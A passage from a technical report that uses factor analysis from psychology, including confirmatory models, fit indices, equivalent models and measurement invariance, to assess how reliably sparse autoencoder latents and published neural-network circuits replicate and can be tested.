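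The matching rules explain less of the difference. Paulo and Belrose required both encoder and decoder directions to match, which can only lower their figure. But encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated in their data, and where the encoder and decoder pairings disagreed, both cosines were usually low, so dropping the encoder requirement would probably not have brought their result near 70 per cent.

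The number of active latents has a moderate effect on persistence. When Peng and colleagues raised it from 32 to 128 in the 4,096-latent dictionaries, persistence fell from 73 to 59 per cent for Gemini and from 69 to 64 per cent for Nemotron. Part of this drop may come from a mismatch with the larger dictionaries, which they did not retrain with 128 active latents.

It is harder to say how much the type of activation matters. An embedding model summarises a whole text, whereas a layer of GPT-2 also has to represent the current word fragment, and the unstable latents in GPT-2 often responded to such fragments. Embeddings may therefore contain fewer of the features that replicate badly. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the layers of language models next.

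The remaining disagreement is about interpretation. Paulo and Belrose write that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow, because the percentage of shared latents falls. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, however, the number of shared latents rose from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856 as the dictionary grew from 512 to 32,768 latents. Both descriptions are correct. It is still unclear whether the unmatched latents are arbitrary or are rare features that each run samples differently. If they are rare features, a larger dictionary should contain more of them. There is little sign of this so far. In the 32,768-latent Gemini dictionary, 54 per cent of the latents had a match in a second run of the same size, and 49 per cent had a match in both larger dictionaries. Matching in both is a stricter requirement, though, so the comparison does not settle the question.

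### Separately trained networks

All the comparisons so far involve SAEs trained on the same network. Comparing two networks is harder because their neurons do not correspond: neuron 5 in one has no particular relation to neuron 5 in the other. Taking the cosine between decoder directions from SAEs trained on different networks is therefore like computing a congruence coefficient between two loading tables whose rows are different tests.

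In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) used Procrustes rotation to align separately trained networks. The networks were small. Some were versions of a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters that tracked nested brackets, and the others were nine versions of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds. McCann ran the same texts through two networks and found the rotation that brought one set of activations closest to the other. Before rotation, an SAE from one Pythia network reconstructed the activations of another worse in the later layers than always predicting the average would. After rotation, it explained between 85 and 99 per cent of the variance.

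McCann concludes that the networks have the same features in rotated coordinates, but the reconstruction figures are weak evidence for this. In the bracket network, the SAE also explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, compared with 98 to 99 per cent for another network's activations after rotation. Good reconstruction may therefore require little more than similar covariances. Comparing when individual latents are active is more informative. In the Pythia networks, the average correlation between a latent's activations on the same text in two networks rose from below 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, which is a real improvement but far from a full match.

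Two of McCann's results seem to conflict. In the middle layers, at least 99 per cent of latents had a counterpart in the other network's SAE with a cosine above 0.5, and the average cosine was above 0.9, before any rotation was applied. McCann also found that the rotation between the two networks looked random. In 512 dimensions, a random rotation leaves almost every direction nearly perpendicular to where it was, so if one network's features are randomly rotated versions of the other's, their decoder directions should not match without the rotation.

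McCann's explanation is that the decoders align while the encoders' inputs are in a rotated frame. But a decoder has to reconstruct the same rotated activations, so its directions ought to rotate too. Another explanation, original to this report, is that the SAEs may have started from the same seed and stayed close to their starting directions. McCann does not say which seeds the SAEs used, and collected only 65,536 token activations from each network to train and test them. Retraining the SAEs from different seeds would test this explanation and take little compute. The study has a single author and covers only small models, leaving larger ones to future work.

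Peng and colleagues avoided the problem of matching neurons by comparing activations on the same 89 million texts. Most of the 131,072 latents in the largest Gemini dictionary had no close counterpart in Nemotron. About 11,000 (8 per cent) had a counterpart with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21 per cent) had one at 0.5 or above. The shared latents included some for specific features, such as mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in source code.

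### The five predictions from psychology

The record of factor analysis suggested five predictions, and the results above bear on all of them.

1. *Two analyses agree on the space before they agree on the axes.* This holds for the unstable latents in GPT-2, which cover much the same region in every run although few of them recur individually. The planted example shows that a shared plane is enough to cause this. Nobody in these studies has applied the more direct test, a Procrustes rotation of the unstable latents from one run onto those of another, with random directions put through the same procedure. McCann's rotations answer a different question, since they align two networks and not two analyses of one network.

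2. *Strong and common factors replicate before weak and rare ones.* This has the broadest support. Song and colleagues' average cosine rises with every step in frequency, and in Peng and colleagues' larger dictionaries the more common latents were clearly more likely to persist. There are exceptions. Paulo and Belrose found a considerable number of unmatched latents that were active more often than those found in every run, and frequency predicted persistence less well in the smallest dictionaries. As for strength, removing stable latents did more damage than removing unstable ones, as the prediction implies.

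3. *Extracting too many factors lowers the average agreement, even if the strongest remain stable.* Average agreement does fall with dictionary size, while the number of shared latents grows. The prediction also says that the fall begins once the analyst exceeds the number of factors that the data can support. That part remains untested in real networks, because nobody knows the number. In Song and colleagues' planted data, where it was 80, doubling the number of latents did leave the runs disagreeing about how to use the surplus.

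4. *Shared choices can produce agreement that does not come from the data.* Here there are grounds for suspicion but no proper test. The common seed in Gemma Scope could have produced such agreement, and so could a common seed in McCann's experiment. A direct test would train pairs of SAEs on different networks, half of them from shared seeds and half from separate ones, and compare the matches. Agreement between collections of text varied widely, but the overlap between the collections makes it hard to tell how much of it depended on shared data.

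5. *A recurring label or a high congruence can hide changing content.* For congruence this clearly holds. The latent for words beginning with "a" kept its direction while its response to words in "ab" fell from 96 to 24 per cent, and Nelson and colleagues found similar dictionaries with very different codes. The cause differs from the one in research on psychopathology, where loadings that were all positive inflated the coefficient. In SAEs, other latents take over some of the cases. For labels the evidence is indirect. Song and colleagues showed that similar directions usually get similar labels, but not that latents with the same label are active on the same texts.

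## Confirmatory factor analysis: testing a structure written down in advance

A factor can recur from study to study because the same exploratory procedure produces it each time. In a confirmatory analysis, the data can contradict the structure the researcher specified in advance. Exploratory studies keep finding the Big Five, at least in part, but the model has often failed confirmatory tests. Psychologists disagree about whether the problem lies in the theory or the test.

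### Fixing loadings at zero

Jöreskog's 1969 method starts from the equation Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ. The researcher fixes some entries of the three tables on the right, usually by setting loadings to zero. A computer then chooses the remaining entries so that Σ, the covariances implied by the model, comes as close as possible to S, the covariances in the sample. In the most common version, called maximum likelihood, the quantity to minimise is

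F = tr(Σ⁻¹S) − log|Σ⁻¹S| − p

Here p is the number of tests, tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries, and the vertical bars stand for its determinant. F is zero if Σ equals S and positive otherwise.

In an example with six tests, vocabulary, reading and spelling have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on a verbal factor. Block puzzles, mazes and paper folding have the same three loadings on a spatial factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.5. The researcher does not know these numbers and has only the hypothesis that the verbal tests have zero loadings on the spatial factor and the spatial tests have zero loadings on the verbal one.

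Six tests have 6 variances and 15 covariances, 21 in all. The model has 13 free parameters: six loadings, six variances of the remainders and one correlation between the factors. The difference, 8, is the number of degrees of freedom, or independent ways in which the data can depart from the model. An exploratory model with two uncorrelated factors has 12 loadings and six remainder variances, but one of these 18 parameters only sets the angle of the axes and doesn't affect the fit, which leaves 17 parameters and 4 degrees of freedom.

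The six zeros also rule out rotating the axes. Rotation would make each new column of loadings a weighted sum of the two old ones. If a new column must be zero for all three spatial tests, the spatial column cannot contribute to it, so the new factor is the old verbal factor, apart from its sign.

Two of the six zeros would have been enough to fix the axes. Jöreskog explains that with k correlated factors, k − 1 zeros in each column do this without changing the fit. An exploratory analyst can always rotate the axes until vocabulary has no loading on one factor and block puzzles have none on the other. The other four zeros are claims about the data, and they account for the four extra degrees of freedom.

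Suppose one of these claims is false. Paper folding comes with written instructions, so it also loads 0.3 on the verbal factor.

| Correlation | If all six zeros are correct | If paper folding also loads on the verbal factor |
|---|---|---|
| Paper folding with mazes | 0.42 | 0.525 |
| Block puzzles with mazes | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Paper folding with vocabulary | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Block puzzles with vocabulary | 0.32 | 0.32 |

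If paper folding and block puzzles depend only on the spatial factor, their correlations with any third test must have the same ratio as their loadings. In the middle column, that ratio is 0.75 for both mazes and vocabulary. In the right-hand column, it is 0.94 for mazes and 1.5 for vocabulary, and no choice of the 13 free parameters can produce both ratios. The exploratory model, which allows paper folding to load on both factors, still fits the right-hand column perfectly.

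Researchers can fix other parameters too. Jöreskog analysed the scores of 649 people on four vocabulary tests, two with generous time limits and two with tight ones. If both pairs measure the same ability, their factors should correlate perfectly. Fixing that correlation at one made the fit much worse. The best estimate was 0.90, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.86 to 0.94, so the two pairs measured closely related but distinct abilities.

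### The chi-square test and its dependence on sample size

To test the whole model, the researcher multiplies the minimum value of F by N − 1, where N is the number of people. For a correct model and a large sample of normally distributed scores, the result follows a chi-square (χ²) distribution, whose average equals the degrees of freedom. With 8 degrees of freedom, the researcher rejects the model at the 5 per cent level if χ² exceeds 15.5.

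A model passes when the test fails to reject it, so small samples make models look better. Suppose the six-test model is slightly wrong, and F would be 0.02 even with data on the whole population. The expected χ² is then about 8 + 0.02(N − 1).

| People | Expected χ² | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12 | Accept |
| 1,000 | 28 | Reject |
| 5,000 | 108 | Reject |

The model is equally wrong in every row. Jöreskog thought that almost any realistic model would be rejected if the sample were large enough. For exploratory work, he recommended treating models as approximations and looking at how much χ² falls when parameters are added. Small samples have the opposite problem. *Applications of Covariance Structure Modeling in Psychology* (Breckler, 1990) reviewed 72 articles that used confirmatory factor analysis or related methods. The median sample was 198 people, and 16 articles had fewer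 than 100, too few to reliably expose a small error of this kind.

Psychologists therefore also report fit indices, which are meant to measure the size of the error rather than the strength of the evidence for it. Two of the most common are the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) and the comparative fit index (CFI):

RMSEA = √[(χ² − d) / (d(N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − d) / (χ₀² − d₀)

Here d is the model's degrees of freedom, and χ₀² and d₀ belong to a baseline model in which all tests are uncorrelated. RMSEA is the error per degree of freedom, so lower is better. CFI is the share of the baseline's error that the model removes, so higher is better. The Tucker-Lewis index (TLI) resembles CFI but penalises added parameters more heavily. The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is the typical gap between observed and implied correlations.

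In the six-test example, an F of 0.02 gives an RMSEA of 0.05 and a CFI of 0.99. If all six loadings were only 0.4, the same F would still give an RMSEA of 0.05, but CFI would fall to 0.89. Weaker correlations reduce the baseline model's misfit, so the same F is a larger share of it. Researchers who look at only one of these indices could therefore disagree about the model, depending on which one they choose.

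Researchers also disagree about the cut-offs. *Exploratory Structural Equation Modeling of Personality Data* (Booth and Hughes, 2014) requires a CFI and TLI above 0.95, an RMSEA below 0.06 and an SRMR below 0.05. *Random intercept EFA of personality scales* (Aichholzer, 2014) accepts a CFI above 0.90 and an RMSEA below 0.08. The stricter values for CFI and TLI come largely from simulations that Li-tze Hu and Peter Bentler published in the late 1990s. In 2004, Herbert Marsh, Kit-Tai Hau and Zhonglin Wen warned against applying such results too generally.

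### Why the Big Five fit badly

The Revised NEO Personality Inventory has 240 items that measure 30 narrow traits called facets, six for each of the Big Five. In *Evaluating Replicability of Factors in the Revised NEO Personality Inventory*, McCrae, Zonderman and colleagues (1996) fitted confirmatory models to the answers of 229 adults. The models fit poorly, and even the most permissive had a CFI of only 0.84, according to Replication Index's *Evaluating the Structure of the Revised NEO Personality Inventory* (2024). Yet when McCrae and colleagues used Procrustes rotation to compare data from the Chinese and Japanese versions with the expected structure, all five factors reappeared. Procrustes rotation can create agreement even in random data, but for 30 facets and five factors, the k/p formula puts the average congruence from random data at only about 0.41.

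McCrae and colleagues concluded that the results pointed to "serious problems with CFA [confirmatory factor analysis] itself when used to examine personality structure". Critics objected that this blamed the test for an unwelcome result. They argued that the theory had predicted which facets belong together, and that the prediction had failed. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom criticised McCrae and colleagues' response in 2006, and Angélique Cramer and colleagues found no support for five factors in a 2012 plot of the correlations among the 240 items.

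Defenders of the Big Five answer that exact zeros are too strict. The 60-item version of the questionnaire, the NEO-FFI, has 300 possible loadings on five factors, and the usual confirmatory model sets 240 of them to zero. Twenty zeros are enough to fix the axes, so the other 220 are additional claims. Some are hard to believe. For example, anger counts as a facet of neuroticism, but angry people also tend to be less agreeable, and Replication Index found a strong negative loading of anger on agreeableness.

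Aichholzer shows how much these zeros matter, using the answers of 2,411 Germans to the NEO-FFI:

| Model | Degrees of freedom | χ² | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each item loads on one factor | 1,700 | 12,526 | 0.661 | 0.051 |
| All items may load on all factors | 1,480 | 4,716 | 0.899 | 0.030 |
| The same, plus a tendency to agree with any statement | 1,479 | 4,273 | 0.913 | 0.028 |

Freeing the loadings removes most of the misfit. Allowing people to differ in how readily they agree with statements in general adds only one parameter and reduces χ² by another 443. Part of the poor fit therefore comes from how people answer questionnaires and is weak evidence about the structure of personality. The indices disagree sharply in the first row, where CFI is very poor but RMSEA meets even Booth and Hughes's limit. Personality items tend to correlate weakly, which lowers CFI, as in the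 six-test example.

The second row is the simplest form of exploratory structural equation modeling (ESEM), a compromise that Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén proposed in 2009. The researcher specifies the number of factors, leaves all loadings free and rotates the axes, but can still use the standard errors, fit tests and group comparisons of confirmatory analysis. Marsh, Lüdtke and colleagues (2010), in *A new look at the big five factor structure*, applied ESEM to 3,390 people's answers to the NEO-FFI. ESEM fitted better than the confirmatory model, and its factors were less correlated. Wrongly fixing loadings at zero can inflate the correlations between factors. If paper folding correlates with vocabulary because of its written instructions, a model that fixes paper folding's verbal loading at zero can fit that correlation only by making the verbal and spatial factors correlate more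 strongly.

Rosellini and Brown (2011), in *The NEO Five-Factor Inventory*, found an acceptable five-factor ESEM solution in 1,980 psychiatric outpatients, though some items worked poorly. In Booth and Hughes's two samples, ESEM fitted better than confirmatory analysis but still missed the usual cut-offs for acceptable fit. The factor scores from the two methods correlated between 0.91 and 0.99 and had almost the same relations with outside measures such as anxiety and self-rated creativity. A researcher who only needs scores may therefore gain little from ESEM's hundreds of extra loadings.

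Booth and Hughes also report that the confirmatory models had the better BIC, an index that adds a penalty for each free parameter equal to the logarithm of the sample size. Aichholzer found the opposite. The difference in sample size can explain much of this. With 2,411 people, 220 extra loadings add about 1,700 points to the penalty, far less than the fall in χ² of 7,810. With 400 people, they still add about 1,300, but the same improvement per person would reduce χ² by only about 1,500.

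ESEM also tests a weaker claim than confirmatory analysis does. In the six-test example it has 4 degrees of freedom, the same as the exploratory model, so a good fit supports the claim that two factors are enough but not the claim that paper folding is a purely spatial test. To judge the second claim, the researcher has to inspect the loadings, which again depend on the choice of rotation. Asparouhov and Muthén have since developed methods that fall between ESEM and confirmatory analysis. One of these, a Bayesian method from 2012, lets a researcher specify that a loading is probably close to zero instead of exactly zero.

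The confirmatory results refute the strict theory that each item or facet measures only one of the five traits. They are much weaker evidence against the looser claim that five broad factors account for most of the shared variation, because a five-factor model fits reasonably well once secondary loadings are allowed. But the looser claim makes fewer predictions, so this fit is less impressive.

### Models revised until they fit

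A researcher whose model fails can usually find a similar one that passes. Standard software calculates a modification index for each fixed parameter, which estimates how much χ² would fall if that parameter were freed. The researcher frees the parameter with the largest index, fits the model again and repeats this until the fit is acceptable. Often the freed parameters are correlations between residuals, which let two tests share variance that the factors do not explain.

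With so many parameters to choose from, some will improve the fit by chance. The confirmatory model for the NEO-FFI fixes 2,010 parameters at zero, of which 240 are loadings and 1,770 are correlations between pairs of remainders. Even if all of them were truly zero, about 100 would look significant at the 5 per cent level.

Such revisions were common in Breckler's sample of 72 articles from 1977 to 1987. Twenty-eight articles modified their original model, and in 23 of these the changes appeared to rest on the data alone. Only two articles tested a modified model on other data. One study started with 80 free parameters and added 37 correlations between remainders before its model passed. Six articles used exploratory analysis to find a factor structure and then "confirmed" it, five of them on the same data.

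In 1992, Robert MacCallum, Mary Roznowski and Lawrence Necowitz examined whether such changes would hold up in new samples. They drew repeated samples from two large data sets and modified the same initial model in each sample. The changes were often inconsistent from one sample to the next, and the modified models gave erratic results when tested on other samples. A good fit after this kind of search is therefore weak evidence about the population. Gregory Hancock, whom Cribbie (2000) quotes, wrote that modification tempts researchers to "trade the hat of hypothesis confirmer for that of the hypothesis explorer".

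Exploring is fine if the researcher reports it as exploring. Jöreskog used confirmatory software to explore 24 psychological tests. He started with four exploratory factors, found 45 loadings that were not significant and set them to zero. χ² rose by 55 for 45 degrees of freedom, which was not a significant loss of fit. This left a clear simple structure, with factors for verbal reasoning, speed, spatial visualisation and memory. But he had chosen those zeros because the loadings were small in the same data, so the test was easier to pass than it would have been with new data.

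Replication Index's defence of confirmatory analysis for the Big Five has a similar weakness. All four of its data sets shaped the final model, so the model still needs a test on a fifth. After many rounds of revision, a single pattern of free and fixed parameters fitted the four data sets fairly well. Most of the models met the RMSEA standard, and several came close to a CFI of 0.95. Some of the added loadings look dependable. For example, excitement seeking, a facet of extraversion, had an average loading of −0.41 on agreeableness, compared with −0.39 in the 1996 analysis. The correlations between remainders were less stable. Among those involving neuroticism or extraversion facets, 14 averaged at least 0.2 in size, but only three were consistent across all four data sets.

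### Equivalent models

A model that fits without any revision may still be wrong, because other models can fit equally well. Two models are equivalent if they can produce exactly the same covariances, in which case χ² and every index based on overall fit are identical. In the six-test example, the correlation of 0.5 between the verbal and spatial factors has at least four possible explanations:

- The factors correlate for reasons that the model leaves open.
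- Verbal ability contributes to spatial ability, with a coefficient of 0.5.
- Spatial ability contributes to verbal ability, with the same coefficient.
- A general ability contributes to both, with a loading of 0.71 on each (0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5).

All four models have 8 degrees of freedom and imply the same 21 variances and covariances, so a larger sample cannot distinguish them, just as it cannot distinguish two rotations. The fixed zeros determine what the verbal and spatial factors are, but they don't explain why the two correlate.

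Published studies have drawn strong conclusions from a single model in such a family. Breckler discusses a 1979 analysis by Richard Bagozzi and Robert Burnkrant, in which people's feelings and beliefs about religion predicted their religious behaviour. The model has three factors, with a connection between each pair. Each connection can be an arrow in either direction or a simple correlation, which gives 3³ = 27 models with the same fit. In one of them, behaviour shapes both feelings and beliefs, as self-perception theory would predict. Bagozzi and Burnkrant also concluded that feelings had three times as much influence as beliefs, but when Breckler set the two effects equal, χ² rose by only 0.75. With 62 people, their data could not establish that the effects differed.

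Only one of the 72 articles in Breckler's review mentioned a specific equivalent model. MacCallum and colleagues (1993) examined 53 published applications and found that equivalent models were common and often numerous. In three cases they studied closely, some of the equivalent models were plausible explanations.

Models that are not strictly equivalent can be almost as hard to tell apart. *Investigating the factorial structure and measurement invariance* compares models of parents' answers to a questionnaire about their 11-year-old children. One has five separate factors, while another groups narrower factors under two broad ones. Both have a CFI of 0.921, a TLI of 0.911 and an RMSEA of 0.036.

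Some fixed parameters cannot be checked by any fit test. Jöreskog modelled 18 ability tests with two factors for each kind of task, such as vocabulary, one for power and one for working at speed. He assumed that power and speed were uncorrelated, but pointed out that the correlation between the two factors for the same task could take any value between zero and one without changing the fit, because the loadings would adjust. Setting it to zero was a convention that let him divide each test's variance into parts for power, speed and error.

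Choosing between equivalent models requires information beyond the covariances, such as the order of events or the result of an experiment. McDonald and Ho (2002) recommend that every report justify its model in detail and present plausible alternatives. This shows readers the remaining uncertainty but does not reduce it.

### Measurement invariance

Researchers often want to compare groups, for example to find out whether one country's pupils have greater verbal ability than another's. Such comparisons assume measurement invariance, meaning that each test measures the factor in the same way in both groups. To check this, the model needs an intercept ν (nu), the average score on a test for people whose factor score is zero:

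x = ν + λf + ε

Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 on verbal ability in two countries, but the translation used in the second has rarer words, which lowers the test's intercept by 0.4. People with the same verbal ability then score 0.4 lower in the second country. An analyst who assumed equal intercepts would conclude from this test that people in the second country had 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 units less verbal ability. If the loadings differed instead, the same difference in ability would produce a larger difference in scores in one country than in the other.

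Researchers usually test invariance in steps. They fit the model to both groups at once, require more and more of its parameters to be equal, and check whether the fit becomes clearly worse. For the six tests in two groups, the steps are as follows:

| Level | Must be the same in both groups | Degrees of freedom | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Positions of the zeros | 16 | The general pattern |
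| Metric | Loadings as well | 20 | Relations between the factors and other variables |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | 24 | Average factor scores |
| Strict | Variances of the remainders as well | 30 | Differences in observed scores, without differences in measurement error |

Requiring equal intercepts imposes six conditions, one for each test, but adds only 4 degrees of freedom because the groups' average verbal and spatial abilities may now differ. These two averages can absorb some of the group differences in test scores. If only the vocabulary test has rarer words in translation, the problem can be detected by comparison with the other verbal tests. If all three verbal tests are harder in the second country, each in proportion to its loading, the model fits perfectly and the whole gap is treated as a difference in ability. Checking invariance can therefore detect uneven bias, but not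 bias that affects a whole set of tests in this way.

Another approach, described in the *Examples* documentation for the statistical program Mplus, adds group membership to the model as a variable. If membership affects the answers to an item directly, and not only through the factor, that item works differently in the two groups. Researchers can also make such comparisons with ESEM, as Marsh and colleagues did for men and women on the NEO-FFI.

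Groups can appear to have different personality structures because they differ in how they answer questionnaires. Aichholzer compared Germans with lower and higher levels of education on the Big Five Inventory, another personality questionnaire. The congruence between their loadings and a perfect simple structure, in which each item loads on exactly one factor, was 0.71 for the less educated group and 0.81 for the more educated one. After he allowed for the tendency to agree with any statement, the figures rose to 0.86 and 0.90, and the gap shrank from 0.10 to 0.04. On the NEO-FFI the same adjustment did not narrow the gap, which was 0.04 before and 0.05 after. People had filled in the Big Five Inventory by themselves but answered the NEO-FFI in an interview, which may explain why the adjustment narrowed the gap on only one of them.

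## Confirmatory tests of a hypothesized feature or circuit

A researcher can test an SAE label such as "this latent represents legal citations" by deciding beforehand what would count against it, much as a confirmatory factor analyst fixes some loadings at zero before fitting the model. Such a label usually comes from a search through thousands of latents, so the test has to account for chance matches.

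### Picking the best of 16,384 latents

Suppose that 25 of 50 short texts contain a legal citation, and that none of the 16,384 latents in a dictionary is related to citations. Each latent has a 50% chance of being active on each text, independently across latents and texts. A latent classifies a text correctly if it is active and the text contains a citation, or if it is inactive and the text contains none.

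For a single latent, the 50 tosses have 2⁵⁰ possible outcomes, about 1.126 × 10¹⁵. If C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts out of 50, the number of outcomes with at least 40 right is

C(50, 40) + C(50, 41) + ... + C(50, 50) ≈ 1.343 × 10¹⁰

Dividing this by 2⁵⁰ gives p = 0.0000119, or about 1 in 84,000, as the chance that one latent gets at least 40 right. The chance that all 16,384 latents get fewer than 40 right is (1 − p)¹⁶³⁸⁴ = 0.82, so the chance that at least one gets 40 or more right is 18 per cent.

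A score of 40 is therefore very strong evidence for a latent that the researcher named in advance, but weak evidence for one picked because it scored highest in the dictionary. If latents were independent, someone who searched the same dictionary for ten unrelated concepts would have an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one latent that scored this high by chance. Real latents are not independent, but the chance for one concept is at most 16,384 × p, or about 20 per cent, however the latents are related.

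One remedy is to require a higher score. At the usual 5 per cent level, a latent named in advance must get 32 of 50 texts right, while the best of 16,384 latents must get 41. This correction requires counting everything the researcher tried, including abandoned labels and different thresholds for calling a latent active. The researcher can avoid the need for this count by picking the best latent on one set of 50 texts and testing it on another 50. A latent that was merely lucky on the first set has a 1 in 84,000 chance of getting at least 40 right on the second.

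### From a label to a test

A label can be wrong for reasons other than luck. If the latent actually responds to any numbered reference, such as "347 U.S. 483", "Smith 2004, p. 12" or "John 3:16", the label would still do well on fresh texts. A fuller test has six steps, each of which rules out a different mistake.

1. *Fix the claim and the pass mark.* "Active on at least 90 per cent of legal citations and at most 5 per cent of other passages" can fail, whereas "related to law" hardly can. This step excludes success by redefinition.
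2. *Use fresh texts, some of them from new sources.* This excludes lucky latents, and labels that hold in only one collection of text.
3. *Include near misses.* With 25 legal citations and 25 passages from novels, the latent for numbered references gets all 50 right. If academic references and Bible verses replace the novels, it gets 25. Near misses exclude labels that are too narrow for what the latent does. Unusual citations, from foreign courts for example, exclude labels that are too broad.
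4. *Repeat the search on a random baseline*, such as an untrained network with its own SAE. This excludes scores that the text and the search would produce without any learning.
5. *Score a rival label on the same texts.* If "legal citation" and "numbered reference" give the same prediction for 90 of 100 texts, the wrong label can still be right 90 times. Only the other ten texts can decide between them.
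6. *Intervene.* The researcher sets the latent to zero and checks whether the model gets worse at completing legal citations, and whether it gets worse by more than after the loss of a random latent that is equally active. This excludes latents that accompany citations without affecting the output.

### One neuron, three meanings

The case for testing on text from new sources predates the widespread use of SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at the ten sentences that most activated each neuron in a sample. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie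 out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top sentences or random picks. Both saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons and 82 per cent of the sets for random directions in the activation space, but in only 14 per cent of the sets of randomly picked sentences. The neurons therefore look meaningful compared with randomly picked sentences, but no more so than random directions. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

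Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of the space. Each collection occupies its own region, and neighbouring sentences resemble one another, so the sentences farthest in any direction are likely to have something in common. Some patterns did carry over between collections. The frequency of a word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 27 per cent of the word-neuron pairs they examined in the novels and 23 per cent in the Wikipedia passages. About 6 per cent of pairs changed in the same direction in both, roughly twice as many as expected if the two collections were unrelated.

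The more recent *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compares using interpretability tools with simply reading the transcript. It presents a system that finds unexpected behaviour by language models and explains it by editing the prompt to see what changes. AI agents then had to predict the results of these experiments. Agents with tools that read the model's activations predicted them no better than agents that saw only the transcript. A tool could describe activations accurately and still fail this test if its descriptions added nothing useful to the transcript.

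### What interventions add

Texts that activate a latent show when it is active, but not whether the network uses it. Factor analysts have only this kind of evidence, which limits what they can conclude about causes. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that in the standard models a factor can cause differences between people, but that this does not establish what causes anything within one person. For example, people who type fast may make fewer errors than people who type slowly, yet anyone who speeds up makes more. Borsboom and colleagues argue that a model must represent processes within the individual to support conclusions about individuals. In *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom discusses Weinberger's objection that any latent variable that is a cause must be a cause within persons.

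Researchers do not face this limit with a network, because they can run one text twice and change a latent the second time. Ablation removes a latent or a larger component, by setting it to zero or by replacing its activation with another value. Steering adds a direction to the activation. (The extension from people to texts is original to this report.)

Removing a component and restoring it answer different questions. Suppose an output depends on two components, A and B.

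| What the output needs | Remove A from a working network | Restore only A when both are disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B | No change | The output returns |
| Both A and B | The output is lost | No change |

A researcher who only removes components would miss A in the first row, and one who only restores them would miss A in the second.

Activation patching is a common way to restore a component. The researcher runs the network on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, copies the component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and calculates

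score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. If the preference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 2 after patching, the score is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4. Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, a guide to such methods, points out that a high score does not show that the component is the only one that matters, and that random components must score lower before the result can show that its effect is specific.

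The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the activation. Suppose a component outputs 10 on every text and the next layer relies on this constant. Setting the output to zero can ruin the network's performance, although the component carries no information about the text. Replacing the output with its average does no harm in this case, but it can in others. If a component outputs 1 and −1 at random, equally often, and the next layer squares the value, the square is always 1. Replacing the output with its average, 0, changes the square to 0.

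Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) therefore recommends replacing an activation with its value on another, randomly chosen input. The component's values then stay in their usual range but no longer depend on the current text. In both examples above, the network would work as before.

Causal scrubbing tests a complete hypothesis about a network. Throughout the network, it replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be adequate substitutes if the hypothesis is true, then compares performance before and after. In one example, the input is three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A represents whether the first number is above 3, component B whether the second is, and component D whether at least one of them is. The third number and component C do not matter. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one of these inputs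 should be an adequate substitute for its activation on the other. C's activation can come from any input.

A hypothesis that permits few substitutions passes the test easily, much as a factor model with few fixed zeros fits easily, though Redwood Research does not make this comparison. Redwood Research suggests starting with a broad hypothesis and making it more specific as long as performance holds up. Even a very specific hypothesis can pass and be wrong, because the test checks only whether each component distinguishes the groups of inputs that it should.

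### Tests of published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tests six circuits that other researchers had proposed. Each circuit is a set of connections between attention heads and feedforward layers. Programmers had built two of the circuits into networks, and researchers had discovered the other four in trained transformers. The tests are based on three properties that an ideal circuit would have.

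- *Equivalence:* on a random prompt, the circuit alone should be about as likely to beat the full model as to lose to it. The test allows a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.
- *Independence:* once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- *Minimality:* removing any connection should matter more than removing a superfluous one. To find out how much a superfluous connection matters, the test adds random paths to the circuit and removes connections from those. It also corrects for the number of connections it examines.

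| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continue "A B ... A" with "B") | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Next variable name in a Python docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object ("John gave a drink to" Mary) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (a war that began in 1973 ends in a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

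The two circuits that fail every test come from GPT-2 small, a small but real language model, while the induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers. The minimality failures are substantial. Removing about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, or a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, would not make the circuit a worse approximation of the model.

A circuit can fail the equivalence test without being much worse than the model. The test counts how often the circuit does better and ignores by how much, so a circuit that is slightly worse on every prompt fails completely. Passing the equivalence or independence test also calls for caution, because a circuit passes when the test detects no problem, which is more likely with little data. The chi-square test of a factor model has the same weakness. Claudia Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study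 how often their tests miss a real problem.

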